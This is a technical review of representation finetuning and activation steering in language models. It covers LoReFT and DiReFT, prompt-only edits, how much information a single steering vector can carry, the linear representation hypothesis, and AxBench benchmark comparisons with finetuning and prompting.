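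Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested both changes on two Llama models with 50,000 instruction-following examples, ranks from 1 to 32 and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. The best learning rate now stayed nearly the same across ranks, and LoReFT improved as its rank rose. They made the two changes together, so their test doesn't show how much each contributed, though they suspect the random start. They also found DiReFT more effective than LoReFT with the new setup, the reverse of the 2024 ranking. This reversal would make sense if the two formulas differ only in how they train.

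### How an edit to the prompt reaches later text

Most of the 2026 experiments on positions ask whether an edit has to continue while the model writes. An edit that stops at the end of the prompt affects later tokens through the keys and values that the model stores for each prompt token. Suppose an edit adds a vector δ to a hidden state h. Leaving aside normalisation, an attention head in the next layer multiplies the state by two fixed matrices, K and V, and stores

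- key: Kh + Kδ
- value: Vh + Vδ

The model compares a later token's query vector with each stored key to set how much attention the token gives that position, then combines the stored values in those proportions. The edit to the key multiplies the position's raw attention weight by exp(q·Kδ/√dₖ), where q is the query and dₖ is the number of entries in the key. If the position originally received 10% of the attention and the edit raises the exponent by 1, the raw weight grows 2.7-fold, and the later token receives 23% of the altered value instead of 10% of the original one. The edit also affects later text through the first generated words, which the model reads as context for the rest.

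*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proved that, within a single attention head, editing one existing token can have the same effect as adding a new prompt token. Suppose the last prompt token has raw weight 2 and value 3, and an added token would have weight 1 and value 6. Together they would have a total weight of 3 and a weighted average value of 4, so raising the existing token's weight to 3 and its value to 4 gives the same output. An edit can set the weight and value separately if some direction in the hidden state changes the weight without affecting the value. Such a direction usually exists because a head reads only a small part of the hidden state.

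The match is exact for one query and for others that differ from it only in certain directions. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that set. Imitating a longer prompt adds constraints, and in measurements on a real model, the match generally became less accurate as more tokens were added or edited. The proof covers one layer and assumes the other hidden states stay fixed, so it doesn't show that a single edit can replace an instruction in the whole model. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), real instructions also act unevenly, like a strong edit at some positions and almost no edit at others.

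Zhu and Zhu applied existing steering vectors to only a short span of tokens, starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, editing even a single token often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave and did less damage to the models' other abilities.

### Editing the whole prompt and nothing after it

To gain speed, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues apply a trained LoRA or DiReFT edit to every prompt token and switch it off when the model starts generating its response. Their method, prefill-only finetuning (PreFT), is meant for a company that serves many users, each with a separately trained edit.

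A GPU processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, so it loads an edit's parameters once and uses them many times. During generation it computes one token per request at each step, and it spends most of its time loading numbers from memory. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. During generation, the first matrix of a rank-8 LoRA update needs only about six operations per byte if 32 requests share the update, and fewer if each request has its own.

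With 512 different edits in use, the prompt-only versions roughly doubled the number of tokens served per second compared with ordinary LoRA.

| Model | Prompt-only DiReFT, rank 8 | Prompt-only LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 2.39× | 1.63× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.21× | 1.83× |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.90× | 1.87× |

The advantage depends on serving many edits at once, since a user can merge a single LoRA update into the weights.

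Editing only the prompt positions probably reduces accuracy slightly. After supervised training on instructions, models with prompt-only edits predicted held-out answers less well than models edited at every position, though a higher rank narrowed the gap. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues then compared 16 matched pairs on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics, and report no statistically significant difference overall (p = 0.083). With the 8B model, however, the prompt-only version scored lower in seven of eight pairs, and by an average of 1.5 points across all eight. With the 1B model, the average difference was 0.3 points.

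Reinforcement learning gave a clearer gap, averaging 2.0 points over 36 comparisons (p = 0.014), but the individual results are erratic. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the accuracy of the 8B model with rank-8 LoRA at every position is 53.5% in the main results and 73.3% in an appendix. Prompt-only LoRA scored 62.2%, which is 8.8 points ahead of the first figure and 11.1 behind the second. Prompt-only edits scored lower in 10 of the 12 GSM8K comparisons, and the team has no clear explanation for why that dataset is harder for prompt-only edits. On MATH, a harder set, most of the trained 8B models did worse than the untrained one, so near-equal scores there are weak evidence that the two kinds of edit work equally well.

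### Training the strength along with the direction

PrOSV, the prompt-only steering vector of Bao and colleagues, edits far less: it adds one vector to a few prompt tokens in a single layer. The difficulty in training the strength α together with the direction v is to choose learning rates that let both of them learn. In one step, the added vector αv changes by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

where Δα and Δv are the changes in α and v. Bao and colleagues require that none of the three terms explodes or vanishes as the model's width d grows. Since Adam changes each number by about its learning rate, the last term is about as large as the product of the two learning rates, and this product must stay constant as d changes. If one learning rate goes up, the other has to come down in proportion. The starting values of α and v must also not grow faster with d than their learning rates.

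These conditions allow more than one choice of scales. Bao and colleagues give v the usual random start, with entries of about 1/√d, and also scale its learning rate as 1/√d. The strength α and its learning rate then scale with √d. With d = 2,500, for example, the entries of v might start at about 0.02 and α at 50, which makes the entries of αv about 1. With d = 10,000, the entries of v would start at about 0.01 and α at 100, which again makes the entries of αv about 1.

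The theory gives only the scaling, so finding the constants still takes a search, done once for each model and layer. Results were very sensitive to these constants. The best choices were an initial α above √d and a higher learning rate for α than for v. When α was fixed at 1 during training, as in some earlier work, the vectors barely steered the model.

Bao and colleagues tested several sets of positions on ten concepts, such as a topic the answer should include. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2. The first number in the table is an overall score that covers the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the second is the score for the concept alone. Each is the best value found in the search, so the two can come from different settings.

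| Edited tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First 4 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

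Editing the whole prompt brought in the concept most strongly but gave the worst answers overall. The prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so this edit alters every word of the instruction. In Gemma's chat format, the first two and last two tokens are markers that open the text and the two speakers' turns, so editing only those tokens leaves the instruction's own tokens unedited. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* is consistent with this pattern.

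Its experiments, published in 2026, used steering strengths of up to 50 or 80, depending on the model, when they added a vector to the last prompt token alone, but only up to 5 when they added one to every prompt token.

The larger test used AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well a model can be made to work a given concept into its answers. It covered 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. All three versions in the table were trained with the same language-modelling objective.

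| Edited tokens and strength | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer, strength from a search | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Prompt and answer, trained strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Four prompt tokens, trained strength | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

Training the strength and restricting the positions each helped on all three models. With a preference objective, training the strength made little difference on the Gemma models, but the four-token edit still did better, by 0.02 to 0.12.

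For the same concept, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector stayed below 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Bao and colleagues conclude that a vector made for the whole sequence can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens. Zhu and Zhu succeeded in doing roughly that, but they used different vectors and tasks and adjusted the strength to the number of edited tokens.

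The steered models also reasoned better when the edit stopped at the prompt. On a small version of GSM8K, the unsteered models solved 79%, 93% and 97% of the problems, from the smallest model to the largest. Vectors applied to the whole sequence cut these scores to 11%, 9% and 7%, and four-token vectors cut them to 51%, 68% and 78%. Part of the loss is an artefact of scoring, because when the concept concerned programming, a steered model sometimes wrote correct code instead of a number, which was marked wrong.

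Halving the strength of the whole-sequence vectors brought accuracy on the two larger models back to 75% and 82%, slightly higher than with the four-token vectors. But the weakened vectors hardly worked when the model was instructed to avoid the concept, scoring between 0.10 and 0.15, compared with 0.43 to 0.71 for the four-token vectors.

### Do long texts weaken the edit?

*ReFT* attributes LoReFT's weaker results on arithmetic partly to the length of the worked solutions, arguing that a longer output necessarily reduces the edit's effect. If attention were spread evenly, four edited tokens in a 20-token prompt would receive 20% of it at first and 0.4% after 1,000 generated tokens. But attention is uneven, and a head can keep attending to an edited token however far back it is. The text generated so far can also sustain a topic or tone.

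Long prompts weaken the effect of a small edit in some models. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, Bao and colleagues measured a concept score of 0.33 for four-token vectors on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.18 for whole-sequence vectors. On Qwen2.5 32B, both types scored about 1.02.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write texts of a requested length, sometimes 20,000 words or more. They expected the effect of prompt-only edits to fade as the text grew. With prompt-only LoRA, the model followed the requested length as well as it did with LoRA applied at every position, in all four length ranges. Prompt-only DiReFT failed because the model wrote far too much, not because the effect faded. On most requests for 2,000 words or more, the model reached the 32,000-token limit. DiReFT applied at every position didn't have this problem.

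In follow-up tests, LoRA worked just as well when restricted to the MLPs, so its success didn't depend on directly changing the matrices that produce the keys and values. Raising DiReFT's rank from 16 to 128 didn't stop the overshooting, so a lack of parameters wasn't the cause. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues suspect that DiReFT adds a fixed signal, which can't convey a length that varies with the request. DiReFT's formula doesn't require a fixed signal, though, because the edit depends on the hidden state and could in principle differ between a request for 500 words and one for 5,000. A more likely limit is that the edit is affine in each state, whereas LoRA also changes computations before the nonlinear steps inside each layer.

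In mathematics, ReFT's problems may start early in the answer. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which a ReFT-trained model began the solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and the original model finished each one ten times. The original model was slightly less accurate with short openings than on its own, and longer openings reduced its accuracy further. If the only problem were that the edit's effect faded as the answer got longer, the first steps should have been the best. The larger drop with longer openings is harder to interpret, because they also leave the original model less room to correct a mistake.

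## Tests of how much a single vector can do

Changing one hidden state can make a model recite more than a thousand words of a book. In an appendix to *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the prompt "ALIC#ID1->" and edited the last token's hidden state in one layer. They trained the edit for 1,000 passes to make the model continue with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The edit is rank-1 LoReFT without the term Wh, so it sets one coordinate of the hidden state to a learned value b.

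The edit has 4,097 parameters, 4,096 in R and one in b, and takes up about 17.5 kilobytes on disk. In most layers, this was enough for the model to reproduce 2,048 tokens without a mistake.

Beyond that length, the 7B model failed abruptly. Its developers had trained it on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so the limit may come from the frozen model rather than the edit. The 13B model did better at lengths up to 2,560 tokens.

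The prompt in this test never changed, so the edit was applied to only one hidden state. A rank-1 edit can change that state into any other if R points from the old state to the new one, so a higher rank could have improved the result only by making training easier. The test therefore measures how much text one freely chosen hidden state can produce.

### What the vector supplies and what the model supplies

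When Wu, Arora and colleagues scrambled the order of the words in the book, both models recovered much less of it. When they used random tokens instead, neither model recovered more than 128.

The book was very probably in LLaMA's training data, so when the model reproduces the original text, the vector may do little more than select what it recites. Each sentence the model writes also helps it predict the next. In a random sequence, earlier tokens don't help predict later ones, so the information that identifies them has to come from the vector. Random sequences are therefore a better test of how much information the vector itself carries.

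Wu, Arora and colleagues put the information in the vector at over 128 bits, or one bit per token, which is far too low. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so picking out one takes about 15 bits. If the random tokens came evenly from the whole vocabulary, 128 of them contain about 1,900 bits, or roughly half a bit for each number in the vector.

The same 1,900 bits can encode many more tokens when the model can partly predict the text. If the unedited model gave each correct token a probability of one half, the vector would need to supply only one bit per token, so 1,900 bits would be enough for about 1,900 tokens. The gap between 2,048 tokens of *Alice* and 128 random tokens could therefore arise even if the vector carried about the same amount of information in both cases.

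*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) supports this explanation. Its experiments trained one vector that a frozen model receives as an extra input token, and measured how much it reduced the model's prediction error on a text. The reduction did not depend on whether the model had seen the text in training or could use learned language patterns to predict it.

Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed up to 1,568 tokens of text from a single input vector, and nearly 800 random tokens. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, the same as in the ReFT test, so a vector of this size can carry more than the 128 tokens in that test. Wu, Arora and colleagues warned that they had guessed their training settings and might be heavily underestimating the capacity. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ and an input vector passes through every layer, while an edit in the middle of the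 network affects only later layers.

### A table of 256 entries

The second test in the ReFT appendix uses many prompts of the form "RAND#ID1->", each with a different ID number and a single random token as its correct continuation. One rank-1 edit of the same kind had to work for all the prompts. It reliably stored up to 256 ID-token pairs, with near-perfect recall at layer 20 of the 13B model. By the same count as before, 256 random tokens contain about 3,800 bits, twice as many as the longest random sequence.

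The edit sets the coordinate along R to the same value b for every prompt, so it can't by itself determine which of the 256 tokens to output. The prompts still differ in the rest of the hidden state, which the edit leaves unchanged, and in their ID tokens, which later layers can read through attention. Training found an R and a b that let the frozen layers combine these differences with the altered state to produce 256 unrelated tokens.

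The result suggests that the later layers can respond to one small edit in hundreds of different ways, depending on the context. Wu, Arora and colleagues interpret it as evidence that hidden states hold many token identities on top of one another and that the learned projection R partly separates them. That doesn't follow from the test, because a coordinate with the same value for every prompt cannot indicate which token to write.

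### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often explain steering with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. On this view, a steering vector for formality works because it points in the direction along which the model represents formality.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* gives two formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis. It proves that one corresponds to linear probing, in which a linear function of the hidden state detects a concept, and the other to steering. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a similar distinction between linear representation, where each feature contributes a vector to the state, and linear accessibility, where a linear function can recover the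 feature.

Storing features in a hidden state as a sum of vectors does not guarantee that a linear decoder can recover them. If at most k of m possible features are present at once, a state with about k log(m/k) numbers, up to a constant factor, can store them this way, but classical results guarantee recovery at that size only if the decoder may be nonlinear. For a million features with 100 present, k log(m/k) is about 920.

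Two narrower claims, which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah set out in 2024, make the hypothesis easier to test:

- Composition as addition: a model represents two concepts together by the sum of their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a counterexample to each claim, using common language models and steering goals. The first is a single vector v with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards the first task alone, adding α₂v steers it towards the second alone, and so on. If scaling a vector controlled the intensity of a behaviour, the four strengths should produce more or less of the same behaviour.

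In the second counterexample, two vectors, v₁ and v₂, each steer well for their own task. Adding them together steers the model for an unrelated third task instead of producing both behaviours as expected.

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make chosen responses more probable. The objective also includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In this kind of training, the penalty usually keeps the edited model's predictions close to the original's. One of the four tasks is to produce responses with negative sentiment. An example instruction is to write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a response succeeds if a judge model rates it as negative. Hewitt used positive sentiment in earlier work but replaced it because ordinary responses already tend to be positive.

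A network needs very little machinery to behave like this. Suppose x and y are the components of a hidden state along two directions, and the next MLP has three neurons, each of which drives one task:

- task 1: max(x − y, 0)
- task 2: max(y − x, 0)
- task 3: max(x + y − 1, 0)

| Edit | x | y | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add v₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
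| Add v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add v₁ + v₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A few more neurons can make a behaviour appear at one strength and disappear at a higher one. For a single component x, the sum max(x, 0) − 2max(x − 1, 0) + max(x − 2, 0) is 1 at x = 1 but 0 at x = 2 and x = 3. Real models have thousands of neurons in every layer, and training only has to find a vector that exploits some of them.

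Competition between behaviours could produce the same pattern with less nonlinearity. Suppose v₁ raises the score of task 1 by 3 and of task 3 by 2, while v₂ raises task 2 by 3 and task 3 by 2. If the scores add, both vectors together raise tasks 1 and 2 by 3 each and task 3 by 4, so the model performs task 3. This explanation requires the behaviours to exclude one another, as answering in French excludes answering in German. Negative sentiment is compatible with most other properties of a response, so competition is a less likely explanation in that case.

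The memorisation tests make Hewitt's results less surprising. If training can find a vector that makes a model write 128 arbitrary tokens, it can probably also find one that meets four requirements at four strengths. In both experiments, training searches for any vector that produces a desired output. Neither experiment measures how often a vector trained for one task has hidden effects at other strengths.

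### Does a working vector mean what its training target means?

Adding αv to a hidden state is a simple edit, but its effect on the model's final state can be complicated. Hewitt's earlier note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why this is possible even though the residual stream is additive. Later layers process the edited state through the nonlinear steps in the MLP and the normalisation, so the final state isn't the old one plus v, or plus any simple function of v.

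The response to small edits is roughly linear. But Cai and colleagues' error bound grows with the square of the edit's strength, so a researcher who tests a vector at one strength learns little about its effect at four times that strength. Some published vectors, such as Turner and colleagues' anger vector, are several times longer than the hidden states they modify.

Even at a fixed strength, successful steering doesn't identify one direction as the model's own direction for a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that large sets of different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour, even to someone with full access to the layer. Counting dimensions partly explains this. Suppose a behaviour is scored on 100 prompts in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Each score has one gradient, and the 100 gradients span at most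 100 dimensions. To first order, adding any vector orthogonal to those gradients leaves every score unchanged, and such vectors span at least 3,996 dimensions.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for the same behaviour from different variations of the prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Vectors that store text also vary. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that training from different random starts on the same text often gives input vectors that are far apart.

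A vector can also stand for something narrower than its label. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that models are easier to steer towards some answer positions or tokens than others, so an extracted vector may not correspond to the intended concept. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same strengths while models either filled in a questionnaire or performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed what the models reported about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did in the task. Someone who checked a "risk-taking" vector only with the questionnaire could easily have mislabelled it.

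### The case for linear representations

Hewitt grants that linear methods often work well, both for steering models by adding vectors and for probing them, and that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure. In an earlier note, he suggests that this is because residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that pass information along by addition. But he objects to treating linearity as an assumption that safety and interpretability work can rely on.

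Much of the positive evidence comes from experiments that edit a linear subspace and check whether the output changes as predicted. *ReFT* cites such work on grammatical gender and number, logical and mathematical reasoning, and the attributes of people and things. Experiments that use interchange interventions are stronger evidence than steering alone, because they set the subspace to values that the model itself produces.

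Some concepts need more than one direction but still fit in a small linear subspace. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports circular representations, such as one for the days of the week. Moving the hidden state along the circle predictably changed the model's answers to calendar arithmetic. Hewitt counts this as a richer structure that can still be read with linear methods.

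When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, no single steering vector can move every day two places around it, because Monday needs a different vector from Thursday. A rank-2 LoReFT edit can do this with a rotation. If the rows of R span the plane of the circle and Q is a 2 × 2 rotation matrix, setting W = QR and b = 0 gives the edit h + Rᵀ(QR − R)h, which rotates every day by the same angle.

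Evidence about the vectors a model itself adds to the residual stream is more relevant to the hypothesis than evidence about trained vectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what individual MLP neurons contribute by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. If the same vector has a similar meaning at many depths, later layers can't be treating it entirely arbitrarily.

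Adding vectors also sometimes works as the hypothesis predicts. In the informal *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, the average of three vectors that did well on different prompts outperformed each of the three. This is a mild test, since the goal was to improve one score. Combining different concepts is harder. Hewitt cites two studies that had difficulty steering for several at once, although both found ways to improve the results.

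The counterexamples are more damaging to a strong hypothesis, in which all features are linear, than to a weak one, in which some are. Smith (2024) draws this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and Hewitt accepts that his results do not refute the weak version.

A defender of the strong version could reply that the trained vectors are unnatural and don't correspond to features. Hewitt sees no reason to call differences between average hidden states more natural, and points out that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and degrade the text less. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction is important to define it formally.

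Better steering is weak evidence of naturalness, though. One vector makes the model produce 2,048 tokens of *Alice* perfectly, but that is no reason to think the model uses that direction when it reads or writes about the book. A fairer test would check whether hidden states on ordinary text vary along a trained vector, and whether the behaviour varies with them. Until someone runs this test on a particular vector, the naturalness objection can defend the hypothesis against Hewitt's examples, but it also removes the usual reason for thinking that a trained steering vector represents its concept.

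## Benchmark comparisons with finetuning and prompting

A trained edit can be useful whether or not it follows a direction that the model uses. *ReFT* tested LoReFT against other finetuning methods on four kinds of task. The first three used LLaMA models, which were current in 2023 and early 2024. In the commonsense test, the model trained on about 170,000 questions from eight datasets and picked an answer without writing out its reasoning. In the arithmetic test, it wrote out a solution before answering. In the instruction-following test, GPT-4 judged how often the model's answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The fourth test used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, on GLUE, a set of text classification tasks.

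| Test | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | Another baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | DoRA, 78.1 |
| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | DoRA, 81.5 |
| Commonsense | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | DoRA, 85.2 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | adapters, 46.4 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | adapters, 50.2 |
| Instruction following | Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | full finetuning, 80.9 |
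| GLUE | RoBERTa, smaller | 84.2 | 84.7 | full finetuning, 85.6 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa, larger | 88.2 | 88.1 | full finetuning, 88.6 |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the length and the direction of weight vectors separately. In the commonsense test, DoRA and LoRA each trained about 27 times as many parameters as LoReFT.

About half of LoReFT's lead over DoRA on LLaMA-7B comes from one dataset, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a described scene. LoReFT scored 93.1% there and DoRA 84.8%. On the other seven datasets, LoReFT led by an average of 1.2 points.

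The arithmetic results also depend heavily on one dataset. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, LoReFT scored 26.0% with the 7B model, while LoRA scored 37.5%. With the 13B model, LoReFT was 9.4 points behind LoRA on GSM8K but within 1.2 points on the two easier sets of word problems. The team had tuned LoReFT's settings on GSM8K, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

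An edit probably doesn't have to do much to score well on the instruction-following test. LoReFT won 81.9% of its comparisons after training on 1,000 examples, a 64th of the data, slightly more than full finetuning won after training on the whole set. If so few examples are enough, the model may mostly be learning a style of answering. In Adila and colleagues' later test against GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger opponent, full finetuning won slightly more often than ReFT.

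On GLUE, LoReFT with the smaller RoBERTa scored more than four points below full finetuning on MNLI and QQP, the two largest datasets, but slightly above it on two small ones. LoReFT had rank 1 here and edited at most 11 tokens. RED trains about as many parameters, but it edits every token and usually has full rank. It fell short by almost the same amounts on MNLI and QQP, so LoReFT's low rank and restricted positions are probably not the main cause. A shortage of trainable parameters would explain why both methods fell short.

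### How comparable are the scores?

Wu, Arora and colleagues copied most of the baseline scores from earlier papers, and such scores can vary a great deal by source. For GLUE, they took LoRA's results from the paper that introduced RED. An appendix compares LoReFT with another set of published results, which includes LoRA with the same number of parameters. On the six datasets that both sets cover, LoRA averages 83.4 in the first set and 86.6 in the second. LoReFT averages about 84 on these datasets, slightly above the first LoRA score but well below the second. The second set's scores may be inflated because the paper they come from reported each run's best epoch on the test data.

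LoReFT also trained for longer, making six passes over the commonsense data and twelve over the arithmetic data, while LoRA and DoRA made three. The team therefore repeated the LoReFT runs with three passes and a batch size that gave the same number of updates as the baselines. The commonsense average on LLaMA-7B fell only from 80.2 to 79.5, still ahead of DoRA, but in arithmetic LoReFT went from 4.3 points behind LoRA to 7.6.

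Other differences favoured the baselines. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose LoReFT's settings on examples outside the test sets, and they point out that much earlier work tuned directly on test sets. But their GLUE procedure was not entirely neutral, because they replaced some random seeds on small, unstable datasets, as the RED paper had done, and kept the best of three runs for each seed on QQP with the larger RoBERTa.

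The commonsense results show that rank-8 edits to at most 22 prompt tokens in each layer are expressive enough to compete with weight updates on these questions. The comparison includes no score for the unedited models, so it doesn't show how much the edits had to change the models' behavior. LoReFT's arithmetic scores don't prove that its formula is too limited, because Adila and colleagues came within a point of full finetuning, on average, with an edit that LoReFT can express, probably by applying it at every token.

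### Steering towards a concept

Steering researchers usually have looser goals than getting a model to give the one right answer to a question. For example, they may want it to work a topic into whatever it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such goals and uses it to compare steering vectors with finetuning and prompting.

AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. A language model then writes a label for each vector, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". AxBench samples 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 responses that contain it. The model to be steered writes another 72 responses, which serve as ordinary examples.

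The test uses ten everyday instructions per concept. GPT-4o mini scores each of the steered model's answers 0, 1 or 2, separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't make up for ignoring the instruction by mentioning the concept more often. For steering vectors, the researchers try 14 strengths, pick the one that scores best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five.

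The table averages each method's scores over the two layers of each model.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds an instruction written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | edits prompt tokens in several layers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full finetuning | all weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | weights in several layers | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | adds one vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
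| Difference of means | adds one vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | adds one vector | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | adds one vector | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Supervised steering vector | adds one vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Prompting was the best method overall, with a large lead on the bigger model, which follows instructions better. Full finetuning was tested on only 20 of the concepts because it takes so much compute.

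The same paper introduces ReFT-r1, which trains one vector w both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The detection score for a token is h·w, or zero if h·w is negative. During training, the edit multiplies w by the average of the highest detection scores in the text and adds the result to every hidden state. Training minimises the prediction loss on the example response plus a penalty on the remaining detection scores, so that w responds to only a few tokens. At test time, the method adds αw, as the other vector methods do.

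The last five methods in the table therefore use the same formula in the same layer, and each takes its strength from the test's 14 options. They can make exactly the same edits, so the differences in their scores, which range from 0.02 to 0.57, come entirely from how each method finds its vector.

The supervised steering vector is the clearest case. Training maximised the probability of the example responses while the vector was added at a strength of 1, but the vector barely steered the model, with an average score of 0.026. When Wu, Yu and colleagues trained constant vectors on the same kind of objective but varied the strength during training and searched more widely for settings, the average rose to 0.65. The first result therefore greatly understated how well constant edits can steer a model.

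AxBench also measures how well the vectors detect concepts, using AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Vectors that detected concepts well did not always steer well. The linear probe reached 0.94, almost the same as the difference of means and ReFT-r1, but was one of the worst methods at steering. When Wu and colleagues picked the autoencoder vector that best detected each concept, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering got slightly worse.

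### What goes into an AxBench score

Sparse autoencoders score low partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favour individual words over broader ideas and that better labels might raise the score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the autoencoder vectors with their own supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score, which changed the ranking even though the formula stayed the same. Their result also shows that the benchmark tests a vector and its label together, since a good vector with a bad label gets a low score.

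The choice of concepts matters for every method. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as very narrow and the instructions as a random sample not designed to test them. A holiday plan can easily mention a bridge, but hardly a programming error. Some concepts are just punctuation marks or common function words. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left these out of its study with human raters because text successfully steered towards them looks the same as damaged text.

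Human ratings partly support the judge model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) summarises the original check, in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between two people. This makes the judge roughly as reliable as a single human rater, but correlations of this size leave a lot of disagreement about individual responses. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces random errors but not a consistent bias toward one kind of response.

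The standard test also trains a separate edit for each concept, so it measures how well a formula works with about 70 examples of one concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) adds a harder test, in which one network must steer towards concepts it was not trained on. The network has 97.6 million parameters for Gemma 2 2B, far more than any edit in the table, and moves the hidden state in three successive steps.

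### Better training and larger models

RePS, the preference objective of Wu, Yu and colleagues, raised the scores of constant vectors and narrowed the gap to prompting. For the Gemma 2 models, the table reports scores from the earlier of the two layers tested. The Gemma 3 models were tested on a different set of 100 concepts and could write longer answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the smaller models.

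| Method and objective | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, language modelling | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

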